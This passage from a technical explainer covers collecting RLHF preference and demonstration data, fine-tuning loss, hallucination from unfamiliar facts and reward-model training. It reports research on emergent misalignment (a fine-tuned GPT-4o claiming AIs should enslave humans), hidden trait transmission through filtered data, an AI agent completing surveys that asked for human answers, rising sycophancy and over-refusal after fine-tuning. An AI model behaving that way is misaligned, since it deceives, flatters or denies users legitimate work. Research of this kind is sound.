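p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

which gives p ≈ 0.84. A majority of five such annotators is right when at least three of them are, which happens about 97% of the time.

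This is an attractive result, and it depends almost entirely on the assumptions. In the table, all three situations produce exactly 73% agreement.

| What lies behind 73% agreement | One annotator is right | Majority of five is right | Pairs that split 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes, equally likely on every pair | 84% | 97% | 18% |
| Everyone misreads the guidelines in the same way on 10% of pairs, with independent mistakes on the rest | 73% | 86% | 20% |
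| 46% of pairs are obvious and the rest are coin tosses | 73% | 73% | 34% |

In the second row, extra votes can't correct the misreading because the annotators all share it. It even raises agreement, since they are unanimous on those pairs. In the third row, more votes add nothing, but a wrong label does less harm when the responses are about equally good.

The split votes only partly help to tell these situations apart. If a third of pairs split 3–2, that suggests many near-ties. But a shared misreading raises the share of split pairs only from 18% to 20%, a change too small to notice. To find such a misreading, the person who wrote the guidelines has to label a random sample of pairs without seeing the votes, including pairs on which everyone agreed, and compare those labels with the annotators'.

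Prolific's project kept the pairs with 5–0 and 4–1 votes and dropped the rest. Collecting several labels on at least part of the data lets developers see how many votes are split, whatever they decide to do with them.

### Tiredness and strain

The calculations so far assume that an annotator judges responses the same way in the fifth hour as in the first. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people working under prolonged strain may come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and reassurance. Their evidence comes from related jobs such as content moderation, where people see violent and abusive material for long periods. They have no direct evidence from people who compare model responses, and they present the idea as a hypothesis to test.

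If strained annotators make a fifth of the judgements, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response, the overall share of judgements favouring that response rises by 3 points. Collecting more labels would not remove this bias.

Annotators who work under shared conditions also provide less information than their number suggests, because their judgements are correlated. If they work in groups of n and judgements within each group have a correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent annotators is the total divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so 1,000 annotators are equivalent to about 48 independent ones. Nobody has measured this correlation for preference annotators, so 48 is only an illustration.

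A developer can look for such effects by storing an annotator number and a time with every label. Choices might drift during a session, or after a run of prompts about self-harm or abuse. If labels stay stable after accounting for topic, model version and guideline changes, the hypothesis loses support. The same records would also show ordinary tiredness, especially if planted and repeated questions are spread evenly through the session. Shorter sessions are the obvious remedy if accuracy falls towards the end, and moving people off distressing material makes sense if the drift follows particular topics.

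### Annotators who use language models

When an annotator submits a chatbot's answer, the developer pays human rates for a model's output. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 33 to 46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, used a language model when asked to summarise a text.

More recent figures come mainly from surveys and vary widely. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones on two platforms in July and August 2025. They flagged 8% of respondents on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk as likely users of a language model. Each group had about 50 people, so the 8% is only four respondents, but a larger sample gave a similar figure. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports keystroke records from 928 Prolific participants between May and July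 2025. About 9% submitted answers apparently taken from AI or some other outside source, despite measures to deter them. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a laboratory that saw signs of language models, such as the words "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do", in up to 45% of submissions.

Fully automated respondents seem to be much rarer. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study in which a detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and around 16% of 400 from MTurk. Prolific funded the study and built the tool. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that chatbots could complete surveys undetected, objected that outsiders can't check the results because Prolific hasn't given them access to the tool.

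Some of the signs that researchers use to detect language model use are doubtful. Of the 100 researchers surveyed in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed language model use, and 28 of those 44 took unusually fast work as a sign of it. But the respondents whom Xu and Malkin suspected were, if anything, slower, with a median of about ten minutes against six for the others. Accuracy is an unreliable sign too. Suspected users did worse on Xu and Malkin's comprehension question, with 67% correct against 91%, but the participants flagged in the keystroke study did better than the honest ones. Language model users may therefore be more likely than others to pass a question planted to catch them.

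Copying and pasting was a better clue that someone had used a model. Xu and Malkin flagged people who copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted using a model, which no one on Prolific did. This method misses anyone who retypes a chatbot's answer, and it can wrongly flag someone who drafts in another program.

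Measures to stop people using AI have had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific respondents to promise not to use it, the number flagged for using it fell from four in 50 to none, though this could be chance. Blocking paste on MTurk appeared to reduce the use of language models, but at least 27.5% of respondents may still have used one, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Xu and Malkin recommend leaving paste enabled and recording its use. Some of the researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues prefer a small in-house group with regular spot checks. Others would permit limited help, such as correcting grammar, if annotators disclose it. Such help can be reasonable for factual demonstrations, but not when the developer is paying for a person's own judgement.

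Software agents that operate a web browser could make paste records less useful. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin found that Anthropic's Claude agent could fill in a survey without triggering any paste or keyboard events. When the survey explicitly asked for human answers, Claude refused all 30 times, but Perplexity's agent completed seven of 30 surveys. The request is therefore worth including, but it won't reliably stop agents.

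Comparisons are harder to check than writing because a click on A or B leaves no text to examine. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, look instead for information that a model's labels don't contain. The developer has a language model label the same pairs, then examines those on which it gave the same answer, say A. An annotator's score is how much more often their answer matches a human colleague's answer to the same pair than the colleague's answer to another of these pairs, chosen at random. Suppose the colleague chose A on 70% of the pairs. An annotator who copies the model always answers A, which matches the colleague 70% of the time in both cases, so the score is zero. A careful annotator matches the colleague more often on the same pair, so the score is positive.

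Zhang and colleagues tested this on 10,461 comparisons by replacing some of the real annotators with simulated cheats. Some copied GPT-4, some guessed, and some nearly always gave the most common label. The method scored a real annotator above a cheat about 85% of the time, compared with 65 to 70% for four other methods. The scores still overlapped, so a low score is a reason to check someone's work but doesn't prove cheating. The method also needs at least two people to label each pair, and it works best when the developer guesses which model the cheats are using.

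## Writing demonstrations and fine-tuning on them

A project to collect demonstrations starts from the skills the model lacks. Lambert recommends first choosing tests that measure those skills, then gathering prompts like the ones users will send. Before anyone writes responses, the developer sets some prompts aside as a held-out set, to test the fine-tuned model on requests it has not trained on. Many projects have a language model write variations on a few human-written prompts, which can multiply the data tenfold. Near-copies can then easily end up in both the training data and the held-out set, in which case the test mostly measures memorization.

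Annotators can then write each response from scratch, edit a model's draft (as in Prolific's pirate project), or pick the best of several model-written responses.

### From text to loss

Each family of models uses its own markers to join a demonstration's messages into one string. Lambert warns that a small mismatch between the markers and the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, can break training. The model reads the whole string, but developers usually mask the system and user text, so that only errors on the assistant's response count toward the loss and the model learns to answer requests rather than write them.

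When a conversation has several turns, the developer must also decide which assistant turns to train on. In an example from Lambert's lecture, a user asks a pirate chatbot how many helicopters a person can eat in one sitting. It replies "Oh just 6," and the user asks if it is sure. If the developer trains on every assistant turn, the silly first answer becomes more likely. If the developer trains on the final turn alone, the model still gets the first answer as input but learns only from the reply to the follow-up question.

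The loss is the average cross-entropy of the response tokens:

L = −(1/T) × Σ log π(y_t | x, y_<t), summed over t = 1, …, T

Here x is the prompt, y_t is the t-th token in a response of T tokens, y_<t is the tokens before y_t, and the logarithm is natural. Suppose the prompt asks how many people walked on the Moon during the first landing, and the demonstration is "Two people did", followed by the marker that ends the reply. The probabilities in the table are invented.

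| Token | Probability p before training | Loss, −log p | Upward pull, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| people | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| did | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| End marker | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.75 |

The average loss is 1.15. Multiplying the four probabilities gives a 1% chance that the model writes the entire reply. If training raises the probability of "Two" to 0.50 and leaves the others unchanged, the average loss falls to 0.75 and the chance of the entire reply rises to 5%.

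The last column comes from differentiating the loss. A model gives every possible token a raw score before converting the scores to probabilities, and a training step raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p. Training therefore has the strongest effect on the correct tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities, whether the cause was an unusual style, a fact the model never learned or an annotator's typing mistake.

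Fine-tuning takes smaller steps than pretraining. The learning rate sets the step size, and Lambert gives a typical rate of 0.00001 for fine-tuning, compared with 0.0003 for pretraining.

Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training and use the held-out prompts to choose one. The loss on held-out demonstrations is an imperfect measure, because a good response can differ from the demonstration in almost every word. For InstructGPT, this loss was lowest after one pass through the data, but Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 passes because human ratings kept improving. The choice also depends on what training follows. According to Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, Apple found that its best fine-tuned model did not become its best model after RLHF. Apple therefore also estimated how much reinforcement learning could still improve checkpoints by having them write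 several responses to each prompt and using a reward model to pick the best.

### Copied errors

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the demonstrations. Suppose 5% of the demonstrations for one kind of question are wrong, and nothing in the prompts sets those cases apart. If the model gives a wrong answer with probability p, and we treat every answer as simply right or wrong, the average loss is

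−0.95 × log(1 − p) − 0.05 × log p

The loss is smallest, at 0.199, when p = 0.05, so the ideal fit is wrong 5% of the time when the software samples its answers. A better model that errs only 1% of the time has a higher loss, 0.240, so training would push it towards making more mistakes. Errors also accumulate in long responses. If each response contains 20 facts, and each fact has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, 64% of responses contain at least one error.

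Always taking the most likely answer hides these scattered errors, since the right answer has a probability of 95%, but it doesn't hide consistent errors. Suppose all the wrong demonstrations are about the second Moon landing, because the guidelines named the wrong crew. Since the prompt shows which questions are about that landing, the model learns to give the wrong answer a probability near 100% for them, and it gets them wrong every time.

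Real fine-tuning differs from this ideal. A model fits some demonstrations long before others, and what it learns from the demonstrations can change its answers to unrelated questions.

### A few good examples or many

In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples to produce a capable general assistant. They argued that models acquire nearly all their knowledge in pretraining, so fine-tuning mainly has to teach a style of response.

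Developers have since moved towards sets the size of Tülu 3's, though Lambert sees diminishing returns beyond that and still considers 1,000 to 10,000 good examples enough for some specialised models. Responses have also grown longer. Alpaca, an early set of 52,000 model-written examples, had roughly 10 million training tokens, while the set for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 had about 20 billion.

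Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 3,468 crowdsourced examples from the OASST1 dataset, and separately on the much larger Tülu 3 set. Comparing the two is a useful test of what the extra data adds.

| Result after fine-tuning | 3,468 examples | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with precise instructions followed | 57.5% | 71.7% |
| Coding problems solved within ten attempts | 83.8% | 89.3% |
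| Grade-school mathematics problems solved | 83.6% | 80.7% |
| Claims in biographies that evidence supported | 36.0% | 34.4% |

The larger set made the model much better at following instructions but no more accurate about people's lives. That fits the idea that knowledge comes from pretraining, but not the idea that a small set can teach everything else. The two sets also differ in content, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

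A developer can test more directly whether a group of examples is worth keeping. According to Interconnects, Apple repeatedly raised or lowered the share of one component in its fine-tuning data, retrained the model and measured the change in performance. Apple found components it could remove with little loss.

### Blank page, edited draft or model output

The shift to model-written demonstrations was well advanced by 2024. Interconnects, drawing on technical reports from Meta, Nvidia and Apple, describes preference data as the only human data left in the leading training methods, though Apple had replaced human demonstrations only in some domains. Developers filter what models write. In rejection sampling, models write several responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the best goes into the fine-tuning set. For mathematics and code, automatic checks can select the responses.

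If developers repeatedly train a model on its own unfiltered text, rare facts and styles can disappear and small mistakes can grow. Lambert thinks that mixing in human data, using several models, removing duplicates and filtering strictly mostly prevents this. But filters can miss some of what a model passes on. In one experiment in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers took a copy of GPT-4.1 that had become malicious after training on insecure code and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence containing a number with unpleasant associations, such as 666, but training another model on the rest could still make it misaligned, meaning that it behaved in harmful ways its developers did not intend. Developers therefore need to check both the demonstrations and the model that writes them.

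Writing demonstrations from scratch makes sense for the specialised work that models still do badly. Editing a model's draft takes less time and keeps the wording closer to the model's own, but an editor can easily miss a false claim that reads fluently. Requiring editors to check each factual claim separately would reduce that risk.

### Facts the model does not know

Fine-tuning on a correct response can still do harm if the response contains facts that the pretrained model doesn't know. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S, using short factual questions such as who founded an organisation. They put each question to the pretrained model with ten different sets of worked examples, taking its most likely answer and 16 sampled answers each time. If every answer across all ten sets was wrong,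 they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

The model fitted the known facts quickly and the unknown ones slowly. At the best checkpoint, after 5 to 10 passes, it had learned few of the unknown facts, and leaving them out of the training set made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had memorised them all and did worse on the other questions. The table shows the accuracy of models trained on only one kind of fact.

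| Pretrained model's most likely answers to the training questions | All test questions, best checkpoint | All test questions, 50 passes | Questions it once answered reliably, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Never right, even when sampled | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

In the last row, the model gave wrong answers to more than two fifths of the questions it used to answer reliably. The middle row shows that facts the model only sometimes recalled were the most useful training material, so filtering too strictly risks removing them.

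Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the decline in other models and investigated its cause. As Qwen2.5-1.5B learned 8,000 unknown facts alongside 8,000 known ones, its accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 percentage points from a peak of 93%. Without the unknown facts, accuracy stayed stable.

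The researchers then invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some had realistic names, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes as names. After the model was taught a million invented places with realistic names, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. With random codes, it fell by 4 points at most, although the model had learned as many new facts. New facts therefore seem to interfere with similar old ones, which a simple shortage of memory would not explain. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding that newly learned answers become more likely even in irrelevant contexts.

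Models also make up things they never learned, which forgetting doesn't explain. Becker and colleagues studied this by splitting the responses in real demonstrations into separate claims and having another model write five questions about each factual claim. The pretrained model answered every question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two of the questions drew a supporting answer and no more than two drew a contradictory one. About 79% of the factual claims met this standard.

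In their most controlled experiment, they kept the number of examples fixed and changed only which factual claims stayed in the responses. They then asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people. Evidence supported 51.8% of what the model wrote when the training set had only known claims, 39.5% when half were known, and 39.1% when none were, so a partial clean-up made almost no difference.

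Much of the improvement came from the model writing less. The model trained only on known claims refused to write 214 of the 500 biographies, compared with 13 for the half-known version, and it produced fewer supported claims in total. When Becker and colleagues rewrote the full dataset in the same way, the resulting model also refused 30 of the 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing.

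The remedy depends on whether the demonstrations are meant to teach new facts. If they aren't, the developer can remove claims the model doesn't already know or stop training early. If they are, Kaplan and colleagues recommend self-distillation, which penalizes the model when its probabilities move away from those of a copy saved early in fine-tuning. This reduced the loss of accuracy from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned the new facts. On 15,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca, it reduced the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7.

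Replacing human responses with the pretrained model's own answers didn't help avoid unknown facts in Becker and colleagues' tests, probably because those answers also contained made-up facts. A better option for many projects is to put the source document in the prompt, so that the demonstration teaches the model to use facts it is given.

### Narrow faults with broad effects

Faulty demonstrations on one subject can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks in which each response contained code with a security flaw and no warning to the user. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to selected questions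 unrelated to code 20% of the time, for instance claiming that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers to these questions, while the newer GPT-4.1 did so about 50% of the time after fine-tuning.

Training on secure code did not cause the misalignment, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns from the intent the response implies, since secretly giving someone insecure code looks malicious and supplying a requested example doesn't. Stopping training early did not solve the problem, because misalignment was already rising while the model was still improving at the coding task.

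In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and isolated patterns associated with toxic or sarcastic characters. Adding the strongest of these patterns to the original model made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. On this account, a model learns many characters in pretraining, some of them malicious. Acting like a malicious one lowers the loss in fine-tuning because it makes all the bad answers in the training set more likely, but the model also takes on the character's other behaviour.

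Researchers still disagree about the cause of emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to explanations that treat models as people and looks instead at how similar the training data and test questions are in the model's internal representation. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on questions before fine-tuning predicts how aligned its answers to them will be afterward. This suggests that the pretrained model largely determines where misalignment appears, which is compatible with both explanations. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the evidence for each explanation comes from different models and datasets, so it can't settle which is right.

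The amount of faulty data needed to cause misalignment varies. Wang and colleagues trained models on sets of 6,000 responses, mixing good and bad, and saw misalignment once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. They also found that further training on just 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

Most of these experiments used faulty responses written by models. Ordinary human mistakes seem less likely to cause misalignment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed functions from real software and on people's wrong solutions to mathematics problems. The resulting models that still wrote coherently gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for those that most strongly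 activated the malicious patterns, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model had written from the same material did. The model had changed both the format and the wording, so it isn't clear which change made the difference. Either way, if annotators copy wrong answers from a chatbot, the data a buyer receives is more like the harmful datasets than if the annotators make their own mistakes.

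### Imitating text the model would not write

Fine-tuning on human text can also make a model less coherent, even when the text is good. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o became mildly incoherent after only 5 to 10 training steps on some human-written datasets. When asked how to keep a neighbour off the lawn, a version trained on harmless Python functions suggested a polite request, then a sign, then urinating on the lawn every morning "to assert dominance". Training caused less incoherence when GPT-4o had first rewritten the human responses very slightly. The researchers suspect that the incoherence comes from imitating text the model would be unlikely to produce. This is plausible because unlikely tokens produce the largest updates during training, even where the annotator's wording is no better than the model's.

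Long responses add another mismatch, called exposure bias. During fine-tuning, the model predicts each token after a correct beginning taken from the demonstration. In use, it has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes. Suppose the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong at each token, and every token after a mistake is also bad. A 100-token response then has about 0.5 bad tokens on average, and a 1,000-token response has about 48, nearly a hundred times as many. If the model recovered immediately from each mistake, the averages would be 0.01 and 0.1.

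Lambert cites a general result from imitation learning, that errors can grow with the square of the sequence length, but treats it as only an analogy for language models because these models choose from a whole distribution of tokens and many different continuations can be acceptable.

To teach a model to recover from its own mistakes, training has to include them. In on-policy distillation, the model being trained writes the response, and a stronger model shows at each token how it would have continued. Annotators can do something similar by writing a correction after the model's bad answer. The bad answer stays in the text but doesn't count towards the loss.

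### Checks for each failure

| Failure | Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong markers or masking | Print several training strings and highlight the tokens that count towards the loss | User text counts, or the marker that ends the reply doesn't |
| Copied errors | Have an expert check random demonstrations of each kind, then sample many answers to each held-out question | The model repeats mistakes found in the demonstrations |
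| Unfamiliar facts | Ask the pretrained model about the claims before training, and retest facts it knew at every checkpoint | Accuracy on those facts falls as training continues |
| Narrow faults | Train a second copy on the same prompts with good responses, and ask both copies about unrelated subjects | Only the copy with the suspect responses becomes harmful |
| Drift from unfamiliar text | Grade the coherence of long responses from early checkpoints | Responses ramble, and lightly rewritten demonstrations reduce the problem |

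The expert can detect a problem from a small sample. If 5% of one kind of demonstration are wrong, a random sample of 60 will include at least one error about 95% of the time. Measuring the error rate precisely takes a much larger sample.

Testing whether the model invents answers requires questions it can't answer, so retesting known facts isn't enough. Becker and colleagues used questions about made-up concepts and questions with false premises, mixed with an equal number of answerable ones. Without the answerable questions, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

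The check for narrow faults needs the most care. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and dangerous advice. They leave out items on the subject of the fine-tuning data, since a model trained on bad medical advice will give more of it. They also measure general ability, coherence and refusals separately, so that they don't mistake a less capable model for a malicious one. It also helps to ask some questions in the format of the training data. When Betley and colleagues requested answers as Python code, some models trained on insecure code gave misaligned responses even though they had seemed unaffected when asked in plain language.

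## Collecting comparisons and training a reward from them

Comparisons work best on responses from the model in training, so developers alternate between collecting them and training on them:

1. An annotator writes a prompt, or software picks one from a stored set.
2. The model writes two responses, and software displays them in random order.
3. The annotator chooses the better response by a stated criterion and records how much better it is.
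4. Developers train the model on the choices.
5. The newly trained model writes the responses for the next batch.

### Asking for a choice

*Llama 2* (2023), a report on Meta's chat model, describes making the two responses more varied by taking them from different versions of the model and changing how randomly it picked tokens. Showing the responses in random order matters because some annotators favour one side of the screen. If the newer version's response always appeared on the left, a habit of choosing left would make that version seem better than it is.

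If the order of the responses is random, each side should win about half the time. Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) recorded choices in *HelpSteer3-Preference* on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The average over 40,476 comparisons was −0.003, so annotators as a group did not lean to either side. Individual annotators are still worth checking, since opposite leanings cancel out in an average.

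The criterion annotators use to compare responses shapes what the reward model learns. Wang and colleagues told annotators to rate each response for correctness, clarity, complexity and length, then compare the responses on overall helpfulness. For code, annotators also considered whether the program had enough comments and followed the usual style. A reward model trained only on these code comparisons got 65.5% of the coding questions right in *RM-Bench* (2024), a test of reward models, while one trained only on science and mathematics comparisons got 68.5%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the criterion explains the code-trained model's lower score, because the test counts only whether the code works.

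Strength of preference is useful but hard to compare across groups of annotators. In the same project, annotators from Scale AI mostly called one response "better", while those from Translated, the vendor for languages other than English, more often chose "slightly better". The vendors may have trained their annotators differently, or the prompts may have differed in difficulty.

Developers mainly use ratings of preference strength to drop close calls. Bai and colleagues discarded choices at the weakest level and treated the rest as equal. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's researchers kept only choices rated in the top two of four levels. They also had annotators improve some of the preferred responses, which gave three ranked responses for each of those prompts: edited, chosen and rejected.

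In a conversation, the person who chooses a reply has usually also written the prompt. They may favour a reply that agrees with them, so Lambert asks whether someone else should judge. But then the conversation couldn't continue until the other person had chosen.

### Why developers collect in batches

A reward model learns from the differences between responses in its training pairs. Early in training, one response may answer the question while the other doesn't. Once every response answers it, the reward model has to judge finer differences, of which it has seen few examples. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) gives this as the reason reward models become less reliable at high rewards.

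Bai and colleagues found that annotators' choices became harder to predict as their model improved. Their final reward model agreed with annotators on 74% of held-out comparisons between the initial model's responses, but on only 67% of held-out comparisons between responses from models trained by reinforcement learning.

Bai and colleagues also tested whether fresh comparisons help when the total number stays the same. One dataset had about 44,000 comparisons of the initial model's responses. The other was the same size, with a third of the comparisons from the initial model, a third from responses that an early reward model selected, and a third from the later models. They trained a reward model and a policy on each dataset, with identical settings, and annotators preferred the policy trained on the mixture. This is good evidence for repeated collection, though they warn that their annotators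 had probably improved during the project, which would also have made the later comparisons better.

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) explains that developers gather comparisons in large batches because updating a large model after every one would cost too much. For Llama 2, Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches, more than 1.4 million in all, and trained five successive versions of the model. Llama 3 went through six rounds, and the researchers made the prompts harder as the model improved.

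Repeated training narrows the range of a model's responses, so Bai and colleagues collected comparisons from several versions at once. It can also weaken specific skills. Llama 2's third version got worse at writing rhymes after learning only from the second version's best responses. Adding the best responses from all earlier versions solved this.

Studies of the whole cycle often don't use human annotators. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), for instance, simulates them with a much larger reward model. This makes many rounds practical, but a fixed model can't reproduce changes in annotators' standards between batches.

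Some recent open recipes rely on other models' responses instead. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that imitating a stronger model's responses no longer helped, but pairing those responses with much worse ones did. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of Olmo 3's pairs match a response from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs, and 10,000 pairs covered longer conversations.

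The quality gap between the large and small models' responses was probably wide enough to make up for the mismatch with Olmo 3's own writing. However, the 7-billion-parameter version's tendency to go along with whatever the user said more than doubled at this stage. Methods like this are better suited to broad improvements in ability than to fine judgements about the current model's behaviour.

### Public datasets of human comparisons

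A team without the money to collect its own comparisons can start with public ones. The counts for the three older datasets in the table come from *Llama 2*.

| Dataset | Comparisons | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 122,387 for helpfulness, 43,966 for harmlessness | A conversation, two replies and one person's choice |
| OpenAI's WebGPT | 13,333 | A question, two answers based on web searches and a preference |
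| Stanford Human Preferences | 74,882 | A forum post and two replies, ranked by users' votes |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 | A prompt, two responses and the strength of preference of three to five people |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | The same, with more difficult prompts and more languages |

HelpSteer3-Preference is the most useful of these for many current projects. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions worked on it. Those who judged science questions had relevant degrees, and those who judged code had worked as software engineers. Annotators could search the web but not use a language model, and they explained each choice in a sentence or two. Just under half of the comparisons cover general requests, and the rest cover science, code and 13 languages other than English.

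Wang and colleagues removed a comparison if any annotator had marked both responses as invalid. They then kept the three judgements that agreed best and dropped the comparison if even those were far apart. This filtering partly explains why annotators appear to agree so well. Their weighted kappa of 0.89 was measured on the cleaned data, so a buyer shouldn't expect it from a new batch. The final label is the average of the three judgements, rounded to a whole number. Zeros count as ties, which stay in the published data but aren't used to train the reward model.

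The responses came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, so they are a poor match for a newer policy. Older datasets also relied on a narrower group of people. Bai and colleagues found that about 20 of their Amazon Mechanical Turk annotators had produced roughly 80% of the data.

Developers can still supplement their own comparisons with public ones. Meta's researchers used public comparisons to train their first reward models for Llama 2, and later kept them in the training data because they saw no harm in it. According to Lambert, as of 2026 nobody has released an open model together with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

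### From choices to rewards

To train on these choices, a developer needs a formula that connects a reward to the chance of winning a comparison. The usual one comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Suppose that every response has a positive strength s, and that its chance of winning equals its share of the total:

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

A response with strength 3 then beats one with strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. A neural network can output negative numbers, so the reward r is defined as the logarithm of the strength, which makes s = e^r. Substituting this and dividing the top and bottom by e^(r_A) gives

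P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the rewards matters. Adding 100 to the reward of every response to one prompt would change no prediction, so a reward of 1.2 means nothing by itself, and comparing rewards across prompts can mislead.

Training looks for the rewards that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The probability of all the choices is the product of their separate probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign gives a loss to minimise:

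L = −(1/N) × Σ log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

Here N is the number of comparisons, x is a prompt, y_c is the chosen response and y_r is the rejected one.

Suppose the chosen response has a reward of 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted chance of this choice is σ(0.8), or 69%, and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the label were reversed, the predicted chance of the recorded choice would be 31% and the loss 1.17. A training step changes the difference in proportion to one minus the predicted chance, so the reversed label would change it more than twice as much as the correct one (0.69 against 0.31), and in the wrong direction.

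If a tie counts as half a choice each way, the loss is smallest when the two rewards are equal. The loss can also account for how strong a preference is. For Llama 2, Meta's researchers subtracted a margin from the difference between the rewards before applying σ, with a larger margin for stronger preferences. With a margin of 1, the example's loss would rise from 0.37 to 0.80, so training would keep pushing the rewards apart. The researchers dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less once they had more data.

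Under the Bradley-Terry model, if A beats B 69% of the time and B beats C 69% of the time, A must beat C 83% of the time. Real choices don't always follow this pattern. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, points out that people's preferences change over time, depend on how the choice is presented and can be circular. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of rewards can represent their choices.

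### Training the reward model without memorising

A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. It reads the prompt and the whole response, then outputs a single number instead of a probability for every possible next token. Meta's researchers started Llama 2's reward models from versions of the chat model so that both would contain the same knowledge. Otherwise, the reward model might fail to detect made-up claims in the chat model's responses.

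Developers test a reward model by setting some comparisons aside and counting how often the chosen response gets the higher reward. All comparisons for a prompt should go in either the training set or the test set, so that no test response also appears in training. Meta's researchers set aside 1,000 comparisons from every batch. With 1,000 comparisons, an accuracy of 65% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. With 100, the margin is about 9 points, which is too wide to choose between similar models.

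A reward model's average accuracy depends heavily on how many test pairs contain responses of similar quality. Llama 2's helpfulness reward model averaged 63.2%, with 80.7% on pairs in which annotators called one response significantly better and only 54.7% on pairs in which they saw almost no difference. Later batches of comparisons can therefore lower the average simply because the improved policy's two responses are closer in quality.

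Developers also check whether the predicted probabilities match annotators' choices. Among pairs with a reward difference of 0.8, annotators should have chosen the higher-scoring response about 69% of the time. Bai and colleagues' reward models passed this test when trained only on helpfulness data, but were slightly underconfident when trained on harmlessness data as well.

A large model can memorise a small set of comparisons instead of learning what annotators value. The table illustrates this with invented figures. The model orders some pairs wrongly, but the gap between the two rewards is the same size in every pair to keep the arithmetic simple.

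| Passes through the data | Gap | Training accuracy | Training loss | Held-out accuracy | Held-out loss |
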